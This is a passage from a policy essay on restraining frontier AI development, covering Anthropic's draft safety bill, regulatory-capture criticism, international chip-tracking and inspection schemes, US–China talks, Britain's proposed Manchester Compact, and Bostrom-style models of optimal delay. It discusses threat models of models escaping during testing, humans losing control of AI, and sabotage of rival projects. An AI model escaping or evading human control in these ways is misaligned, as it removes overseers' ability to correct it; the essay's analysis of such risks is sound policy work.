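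His essay asks for more than the draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a much narrower power to block a model's release or use. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge. This review would protect against abuse, but the department would have to prove a particular danger in advance, which is hardest when a system is new and nobody knows what it can do.

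The draft and the essay also differ on state laws. The draft would override some of them on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while the essay calls for a federal law that mainly sets minimum standards and leaves states free to go further in most areas. Any bills Anthropic supports in Congress next year will therefore be evidence of its position, along with the essay.

### The charge of regulatory capture

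David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, calls plans like these regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out their competitors. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. In August 2026 he compared federal testing of models to the queue at a driving-licence office, warned that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and predicted that such delays would let China win. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a sympathetic account, collects these remarks.

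Sacks accepts that a loss of control is a legitimate concern but thinks Anthropic exaggerates it. Constantin reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Amodei thinks companies should face both. He argues that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a careless company from being sued, and that lawsuits alone aren't enough to ensure safety. He is right about lawsuits if the harm might be too large to compensate. Sacks's preference makes more sense for ordinary product failures, where a court can examine what went wrong and an approval process might delay many useful products to prevent a few bad ones.

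The usual response to the worry about start-ups is to exempt them. As Baker Botts describes it, Anthropic's proposed framework applies to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test is useful because a revenue test alone would miss a well-funded laboratory that built a dangerous system before it had anything to sell.

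An exemption doesn't help a company that is about to outgrow it. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one that has just reached $500 million spends 10%. Government-funded tests or fees that rise with revenue would reduce this disadvantage. A small company whose next system could do as much damage as a large one's would still need to meet the same safety standard.

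Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects even to rules aimed only at the largest developers, arguing that they can afford the lawyers to write those rules for themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. That complaint is slightly overstated, because Amodei does ask for a defined procedure. But a procedure doesn't guarantee good judgement, and an agency could approve too much as easily as too little. Companies can capture a regulator to weaken its standards or to shut out competitors. Published reasons, a right of appeal and a ban on officials moving straight into jobs at the companies would make both kinds of capture harder.

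Sacks also fears censorship. He predicts that officials would withhold approval until a company dealt with their concerns about "disinformation", and that this would lead to a surveillance state. The June order against Anthropic's models shows that a government can act abruptly and with little explanation, so political misuse is a serious risk. The natural protection is a short list of grounds on which officials may block a model. In a June essay, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, Amodei limited the power to biological weapons, cybersecurity, control over AI systems and automated AI research. By November, according to Diario TI, the areas for testing included national security, a much vaguer term that could cover almost anything an administration disliked. A statute that named specific dangers, and let a court check whether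 the evidence concerned one of them, would give officials less room to punish a company for its models' output.

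## Restraint across borders

A federal law could bind every developer in the United States, but a developer in another country could still take the next dangerous step. Of the nine companies in the 2026 safety index, Mistral is French, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese. Congress could keep their models out of the American market, but it couldn't stop them from training new ones at home.

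An American law would still let American companies use their whole lead of six to 12 months over China for safety work. If they waited longer, Chinese companies, which disclose much less safety work, could overtake them. Fear of this also makes a national law harder to pass, since opponents such as Sacks can argue that delay would let China win.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about national regulation than about restraint between rival states, because states have no government above them. An authority able to compel all of them would be close to a world government, and he isn't sure that would be desirable even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI. States have weaker tools, including treaties, export controls and inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. With any of these, each side needs a way to check whether the other is keeping its commitments.

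### What inspectors could count

Few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced chips. Governments with power over these companies could record where each new chip goes, or block its sale. The record would miss smuggled chips and those that China makes for itself.

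Large data centres are also hard to hide. An advanced AI chip and its cooling use very roughly as much electricity as an American home, so a site with 100,000 chips needs the power supply of a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A developer could spread a training run across several smaller sites, but slower links between them would make the run less efficient.

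An agreement could combine these clues in four steps:

1. Each country declares its large data centres and the number of chips in each.
2. Other countries compare the declaration with chip sales, satellite images and electricity use.
3. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and ask about any that are missing.
4. Devices attached to the chips record how operators use them.

The last step needs the most new technology. Carlsmith points to several ideas in Aguirre's 2025 proposal. Manufacturers could build chips that report their location, connect only to an approved group of other chips, or stop after a set number of calculations until they receive new permission. Chips could also produce a cryptographic record of a training run, letting a developer prove how much computing power it used without revealing its code. But a government that keeps the chips in its own buildings can try to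 tamper with them, so inspectors would still have to visit.

A country might also expel the inspectors. Carlsmith thinks enforcing an agreement may require the threat of cyberattacks or air strikes, and that countries could even build their approved data centres where the other side could easily hit them, which would give each country something to lose by cheating. But an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

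### Secret research on better methods

Chip counts become less informative over time, because better methods keep lowering the computing power needed to match a given system. Suppose the leading developers pause, while a hidden project has a fraction f of the leader's computing power and makes its methods r times as efficient each year. It reaches the paused frontier after t years:

t = ln(1/f) / ln(r)

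| Yearly gain in efficiency | Project with 10% of the leader's computing power | Project with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: five to 14 months). At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year (range: 1.8 to 5.3). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and other colleagues, combined results from many benchmarks and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly in line with earlier work.

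A pause would probably slow the hidden project, since the project would have fewer researchers to learn from and fewer chips for experiments. Some methods may also help a huge training run much more than a small one. But AI systems that can do research might speed the project up, even with a small staff.

Efficiency gains would also make the inspectors' job harder. If efficiency tripled every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. Inspectors who at first looked for sites using as much power as a city would then have to find sites using only as much as a factory. The agreement could lower its limits every year to keep up, as Carlsmith suggests, but the limits would gradually come to cover universities and ordinary companies.

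Chip controls that can't stop a hidden project are still useful because they give others more time to find it. Suppose intelligence services have a 30% chance of discovering the project in any given year. They would have a 53% chance of finding it before it finished if it needed 2.1 years, and a 78% chance if a chip shortage stretched this to 4.2 years.

Monitoring the research itself would be much more intrusive, because a government would have to know what thousands of scientists and programmers were working on, at home and in rival countries. Carlsmith finds this kind of surveillance much scarier than chip controls. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, but that secret progress could cause a pause lasting decades to fail. He also thinks those first few years would be the most valuable for alignment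 research.

### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate and so relies on trust. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people.

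In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but learned the scale of the Soviet bioweapons programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the breach in 1992.

The lack of inspections also let Soviet officials go on believing that the Americans were cheating, although the United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, assumed this until he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections can therefore reassure rivals that a country is complying, as well as catch cheating. That reassurance matters a great deal if the AI race is a stag hunt.

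An AI agreement would have one advantage over the biological ban, because a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to mistake for anything else, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. But research on better training methods is at least as easy to hide as work on anthrax and has as many innocent uses. The Soviet programme ran for about 15 years under the treaty before Pasechnik's defection, and a hidden AI project with a tenth of the leader's computing power might need to go undetected for only two years.

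### Judging a rival's safety case

Even if the inspections work and both sides stop, one will eventually say that its next system is safe and ask to continue. Within a country, an approval gate can handle such a request, because a neutral agency can read a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. Carlsmith considers handling these requests between rival states one of the hardest parts of the problem.

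To judge an American safety case, an international body would need to know how the developer trains the model, what researchers found inside it and how staff contain it. Some of the body's experts might be Chinese, or secretly work for China. American officials would expect everything they submitted to reach Beijing, and Chinese officials would have the same fear about Washington. If either government suspected the other of running a hidden project, it would also expect its own safety case to help that project. If efficiency normally triples each year, a leaked method that doubled the hidden project's efficiency would save it almost eight months.

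There are several ways round this, and all of them have a cost:

- **Share everything.** Nobody has secrets left to protect, but the leading country gives up its lead in methods, and hidden projects elsewhere may benefit from leaks.
- **Approve nothing.** Nobody has to submit a safety case, but the agreement has no way to let a safe system through.
- **Use neutral experts.** They could come from countries with no frontier developer, though both sides would have strong reasons to bribe them or spy on them.
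- **Let a machine check.** A sealed computer could examine the evidence, report only a yes or a no and then erase everything. Both sides would have to trust the computer, and a safety case usually calls for judgement as well as calculation.

Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted checking and neutral evaluators as possibilities without claiming either would work. He is less worried about sharing safety research, because each side could in principle meet the standard with its own techniques.

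A limit on computing power, like the one Lifland wants for AI research, would avoid most of the problem, although it would treat careful and careless developers alike. That may be acceptable in a first agreement between countries that don't trust each other, as long as the limit is meant to last only a few years.

### Four designs for international restraint

The main proposals differ in how much they ask rivals to agree on.

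| Design | Who must agree | How members enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty to halt progress | The United States, China and most other countries with many chips | Chip tracking, inspections and legal bans on dangerous research | Secret research continues, or a new government withdraws |
| Joint international project | The countries that merge their work | Shared control of the chips and the models | Members fight over control, or one leaves with the secrets |
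| Alliance of democracies | The allies, especially those that make chips and chip-making machines | Export controls, military strength and a share of the benefits | Rivals make their own chips, or the allies hurry to stay ahead |
| Threat of sabotage | Nobody | Cyberattacks or air strikes on a rival's project | A project stays hidden, defences improve, or an attack leads to war |

Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's AI. The treaty largely avoids the approval problem, because countries wouldn't keep asking for permission to go further. But the two rivals would have to agree to a halt and keep to it through changes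 of government, possibly for many years.

In a joint project, governments would pool their chips and researchers, as European countries pooled their work on particle physics at CERN. The members could judge each safety case together because they would have access to the same secrets. They would still need chip controls to hold back everyone outside the project.

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* favours an alliance of democracies that would keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries and use its stronger AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. The plan leaves limited room for restraint, because the allies would have to stay ahead and so could slow down only as far as their lead allowed. Trying to extend that lead might push them to develop AI more capable than they could keep safe.

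On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department used such leverage to try to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, which earlier controls had evidently failed to prevent. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures, and it has its own leverage because American manufacturers need its gallium, germanium and antimony.

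Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the fourth design in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the rival's project, and the threat of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. The design needs no treaty and grows out of existing rivalries, which Carlsmith counts as a serious advantage. He still thinks it looks dangerously unstable, partly because it stops working once countries can defend their projects.

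Another danger is that two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Both governments might then go to war expecting to win.

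The designs can also support one another. A treaty could specify what each country must declare, export controls could keep chips from countries that refused to join, and the threat of sabotage could deter members from cheating. The more the agreement relies on threats, though, the less willing a rival may be to show inspectors where its data centres are.

### Too much power in one place

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate too much power. Within a country, the agency that approves AI systems doesn't have to build or own any. This separation is harder between countries because there is no neutral party to approve systems. The task may fall to a single joint project, or to one country strong enough to impose its rules on all the others, and whoever took it on would also control the most powerful AI in the world.

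The risk is greatest in the joint project and in an alliance that depends on military superiority. A treaty that halts progress doesn't create a stronger AI for anyone to control, but its inspectors might still need extraordinary powers. They would need even greater powers if they had to search for secret research as well as count chips.

AI can also concentrate power if nobody restrains its development. A company or government that won the race might gain the same dominance, unchecked. Even a government that didn't believe in misalignment might therefore join an agreement to keep rivals from achieving military supremacy. Carlsmith notes that the extra time gained through restraint could also help countries adapt their courts, parliaments and other checks on power.

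He suggests dividing oversight between several independent bodies, publishing their work and giving the agreement an end date. Each safeguard could also weaken the restraint. Several bodies may be slow to respond to a breach, publication may expose secrets, and people running a hidden project would know how long they have to wait. A short, renewable agreement seems better than a permanent one, because a mistake in its design would be easier to correct.

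### Losing ground to authoritarian states

Democracies could lose ground in three ways. They might regulate their companies while authoritarian states don't, a joint pause might give those states time to catch up, or the approval process might reveal valuable methods to them. Cheating may also be easier in a country without a free press or independent courts. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons for years while the United States had no comparable programme.

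Suppose both countries agree to a two-year pause, but one secretly continues with 10% of the leader's computing power. If it made threefold gains each year, it would be about five weeks from matching the frontier when the pause ended. If the democracies had kept their promise, they would have lost most of their lead.

Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. Some argue that permanent dictatorship wouldn't be nearly as bad as extinction, or that nobody could control a superintelligent system anyway. He doubts that either argument justifies ignoring the danger. A dictatorship with superhuman AI might be very hard to overthrow.

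But racing may not protect democracy either. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States could lose the race, or that humanity could lose control of AI no matter who was ahead. They write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, an American decision to race could prompt China to race too. But China's intentions could change, so this is a better argument for seeking an agreement that both sides can check than for relying on Chinese restraint.

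In principle, an agreement could freeze every country's AI capabilities at their current level, which would preserve the democracies' lead. But China would have less reason to sign an agreement that kept it behind. The United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as chips or access to the benefits of AI, and each concession would reduce the lead the freeze was meant to protect.

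### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements, in which the Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call them an AI dialogue. The difference is mainly in vocabulary, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including today's systems.

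US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help with risk evaluation, but it would not limit what either country may build.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that before the channel can work properly, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an AI system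 accidentally shutting down a hospital.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. Accounts of the summit don't make clear whether officials also held the dialogue session planned for November.

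The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such a rule might reduce the risk of accidental war, but it wouldn't affect how fast either country trained more powerful models.

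Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship now allows. China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze. The channel could still be a useful start. If the two governments can agree on what counts as a serious incident and report one honestly, they will have some evidence that they could also agree on what to inspect.

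### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

In September, before the United Nations General Assembly met, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. The United States and China didn't endorse the call, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told the assembly that he wanted a single set of global standards and would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek them.

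On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

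The second and third principles resemble the disclosure and audit laws that some countries and American states already have. The first could lead to restraint if it meant that nobody could build a system until people could control it. But the published outline doesn't specify who would decide whether people could control a system, or what would happen to a country that went ahead anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and they may answer some of these questions.

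The institute gave Burnham a strong reason to hurry. It wrote in a letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, but he accepts that the world can't wait until then to act.

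Britain also plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids burdening British companies alone, but it leaves Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, without a dedicated British AI law during the talks.

The largest obstacle is that the compact needs American and Chinese support. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an enikos.gr article that draws on Politico's reporting, says that few people in the British government know what form the compact will take, and that Miami is likely to bring private talks rather than real progress. One person familiar with the plans compares the approach to a "coalition of the willing", in which interested countries go ahead without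 waiting for everyone. Such a coalition could agree on common tests and pressure companies that want to sell to its members. But without the United States and China, it would have no direct authority over most of the companies able to take the next dangerous step.

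## How much delay is worth its costs

Even if restraint worked perfectly, with every developer in every country stopping when the evidence called for it and resuming once the next step was safe, delay would still do harm. People would go on dying of diseases that safe superintelligent AI might cure, and humanity would stay exposed for longer to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Eventually, another month or year of waiting would do more harm than good. When that happens depends mostly on how fast waiting makes AI safer and on whose lives count.

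### The case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He also assumes that failure would kill everyone at once.

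If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching lengthens the average life as long as the probability x of catastrophe is below about 97%, the point at which (1 − x) × 1,400 equals 40. This assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Waiting becomes attractive if it makes the launch safer. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate (1 in 40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and p₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today. Safety research lowers that chance at a continuous rate r. The delay that gives people the longest average life is:

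t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is eight months, after which the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone. The table gives some of Bostrom's other results.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
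|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A high starting risk justifies waiting only if the risk falls fast enough. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, more people would die of other causes during a delay than the safer launch would be expected to save. If the risk halves every year, starting at 99% instead of 20% adds only 2.3 years to the best delay. The starting level matters much more when progress is slow, as the top row shows.

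Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the system itself and use it in their research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and at 5% or less after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. The shorter pause ends when the fast progress does. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

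That advice assumes a trained system is safe while it waits to be deployed. If it could escape during testing, the pause would have to come before the training run. A pause of 1.3 years is also much longer than the few months that separate the leading American developers, so no company could take it alone without falling behind.

### A lower death rate

Carlsmith accepts the structure of this argument but thinks it supports a longer delay. He divides about 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people and gets a yearly risk of death of 0.75%, less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. He says he hasn't fully worked out why the figures differ, but he thinks Bostrom's is wrong by enough to matter.

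Ageing seems to explain the difference between the two death rates. At a constant 2.5% a year, people would live 40 more years on average, but real death rates are low for most people now alive and rise as they get older. Over a five-year delay, about 12% of today's population would die at 2.5% a year, and about 4% at 0.75%. The world's 170,000 deaths a day fit the lower rate, so Carlsmith's 0.75% is the better number for a delay of a few years.

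For the risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, putting 0.75% into the formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people would age while they waited, but the change shows how much Bostrom's shorter delays depend on one assumption.

For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk, or roughly 10% over a century, that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. He concludes that another year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, even if safe superintelligence would remove both background risks completely. He thinks that should be quite easy for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

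### The year in which delay stops paying

We can make this break-even point exact. Let b be the yearly background risk, p the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and q the chance if it happens a year later. Waiting gives a better chance of reaching a good future when (1 − b)(1 − q) is greater than 1 − p, or:

p − q > b(1 − q)

The left side is the fall in AI risk, and the right side is the chance of dying during the year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. Binder (2021) worked out much the same rule for civilisation as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

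Safety research probably gets harder as people solve the easier problems. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, the first year of delay cuts it by five percentage points, and each later year cuts it by half as much as the year before. With Bostrom's death rate, a year of delay has to cut the risk by about 2.2 points to be worth it. With Carlsmith's figures, the threshold is about 0.7 points for individuals and 0.09 points for civilisation.

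| Year of delay | Risk at the start of the year | Fall during the year | Worth it at 2.5%? | At 0.75%? | At 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 15% | 2.5 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.25 points | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 11.3% | 0.63 points | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | 10.6% | 0.31 points | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3% | 0.16 points | No | No | Yes |
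| 7 | 10.2% | 0.08 points | No | No | No |

Delay stops being worthwhile in year three, four or seven, depending on the standard. These numbers are invented. Nobody can yet measure the risk from AI to within a percentage point, so a regulator using the rule would have to estimate roughly whether safety research was still producing large improvements.

### Counting future generations

The 0.1% standard is the natural one for someone who gives most weight to future generations. A loss of control might stop humanity from having descendants, while sixty million deaths a year, though a terrible loss, would not, so such a person should accept a longer delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the 0.1% standard supports waiting about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1%.

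Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a comment on the paper, he wrote that he would not defend its standpoint as the correct one, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. A critic objected that existing people also care about their children and about the world's survival. The paper partly answers this by suggesting that the old may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young want to hurry for their grandparents', so these concerns roughly cancel out. But a wish for humanity to survive doesn't cancel out this way. Carlsmith adds that if the model described people's interests correctly, they should be obsessed with staying alive until superintelligence arrives, and they clearly aren't.

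In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. It does show a conflict of interest, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one.

Concern for the future doesn't justify waiting for certainty, either. Carlsmith criticises advocates who want restraint even when the risk is 1% or less, however slowly that risk is falling, or who would lift restraint only after something like a formal proof of safety. In the table the risk never falls below 10%, so anyone who insisted on 1% would wait for ever. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity.

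Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a long delay is that the world may become more dangerous in the meantime, for instance because existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build. If the background risk to civilisation were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, further delay in the example would stop being worthwhile in year four instead of year seven. He still expects the easiest safety improvements to be worth waiting for, and he points out that the first years after safe superintelligence arrives might be dangerous too, which would make hurrying less valuable.

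### Progress stored up during a pause

A common objection is that a pause only stores up progress. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so when the pause ends, developers can train a far more powerful system than any before it. AI researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. Bostrom warns that the resulting jump could be riskier than steady progress, because there would be no systems in between to learn from. In the extreme case, a pause could last until people can run dangerous models on home computers.

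Suppose the available computing power and the efficiency of training methods both triple every year. Effective computing power then grows ninefold each year. If a three-year pause stopped large training runs but nothing else, developers could use 729 times as much effective computing power on the day it ended as on the day it began. They would reach that level on the same date as without the pause, so safety researchers would gain no time and would lose three years of work with intermediate systems.

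The objection is much weaker if the pause also slows the growth of chips and ideas. Companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips, and researchers can't test methods at a larger scale. If each factor grew only 1.5-fold a year during the pause, the jump at the end would be about 11-fold, little more than a normal year's progress. Developers would reach the 729-fold level about 1.9 years later than without a pause. A three-year pause therefore delays progress by between zero and three years, depending on how much it slows chips and ideas.

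A step-by-step regime can prevent the jump even if progress has built up at full speed. Regulators could allow a ninefold increase, let researchers study the new system, and then decide on the next increase. The 729-fold jump would become three steps, each about as large as a normal year's progress. With one long pause, people have to choose the end date before they know what the safety research will find.

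*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives some support for deciding when to launch as evidence comes in. In one version of the model, researchers don't know how dangerous a system is, but they can occasionally run tests that a riskier system is more likely to fail. Compared with choosing a date in advance, testing doubles the average wait in one scenario from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because systems that pass can launch sooner, though the average risk rises slightly. People are better off on average with testing in both scenarios.

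Approval in steps still leaves an overhang while everyone waits, and a country that broke the agreement could use all of it at once. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who both comply with a pause. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. In the model's baseline, the agreement can support a review date no later than about 19 months after it begins. Raising the limit regularly would relieve some of this pressure, provided the safety evidence justified each increase.

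A pause can also last too long. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Each new group of decision-makers may have its own reasons to put off the launch if they are neither old nor ill. A step-by-step regime could stall in the same way, so it needs a deadline for reviewers to either approve the next step or explain what evidence is still missing.

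### What to do with the time

The value of a delay depends on the work people do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the later danger that a month of research prevents with the danger that existing AI systems pose during that month. Suppose the later risk is 20% and a month of research removes a fiftieth of it, or 0.4 percentage points. If existing systems add 0.1 points of risk in that month, waiting is worth it. A developer learns faster and gains more from each month if it moves more of its computing power to safety work during the pause, but it may gain very little if it leaves its chips idle.

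The main proposals for using the time need very different amounts of it.

| Use of the time | Delay it might need | What the pause would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research by people | Nearly five years in the earlier worked example | Experiments on existing models |
| Alignment research by AI | From none to more than eight months in the same example | Capable AI researchers and many chips |
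| Biological enhancement of human intelligence | More than a decade | Research on people, perhaps with help from AI |
| Emulation of human brains on computers | Very long without AI, shorter with it | Brain research, then many chips to run the emulations |

Carlsmith favours automated research, though this rules out the simplest kind of halt, shutting down every powerful model, because that would also shut down the models doing the research.

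Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want to use a delay to make people smarter, because they think even the most brilliant people alive today couldn't solve the alignment problem, but enhanced humans might. Scientists would have to find a method that works and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. If the method involved editing embryos, the research would also have to wait for those people to grow up. Carlsmith notes that enhanced people might seize power, for much the same reasons that AI might.

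Emulation would avoid the slowness of biology. A faithful digital copy of a researcher's brain could run fast and in large numbers, as an AI researcher could, but with human motives. Carlsmith thinks this is far off. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a much larger effort could make a big difference. Even with extensive AI help, he expects emulation to take longer than building good automated alignment researchers, because experiments on brains are slow.

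The year-by-year rule would reject enhancement immediately, since the risk from AI might not fall at all for ten years and then fall a long way. We have to compare the whole delay with the whole benefit instead. Suppose the project takes 12 years and the risk from AI starts at 20%. To be worth the delay, the project would have to cut that risk by about one percentage point if the background risk is 0.1% a year, and by almost eight points if it is 0.75%. At Bostrom's 2.5%, the project wouldn't be worth it even if it made AI perfectly safe, because about a quarter of the people it was meant to protect would have died by the time it finished.

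The result is different for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. If the risk starts at 99%, a 12-year project that lowers it by half a percentage point is worth it even at the 2.5% death rate, since people have almost nothing to lose by waiting. The case for enhancement therefore depends on being nearly certain that faster kinds of alignment research will fail. Carlsmith doesn't share that certainty, and he also doubts that restraint could last long enough.

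### Narrower tools in the meantime

People lose less from delay if they can have some of AI's benefits while they wait. *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre's 2025 proposal for tool AI, argues that building narrower tools would still be an enormous industry. Training and running smaller models would take huge numbers of specialised chips, and companies would work on making those models better instead of larger.

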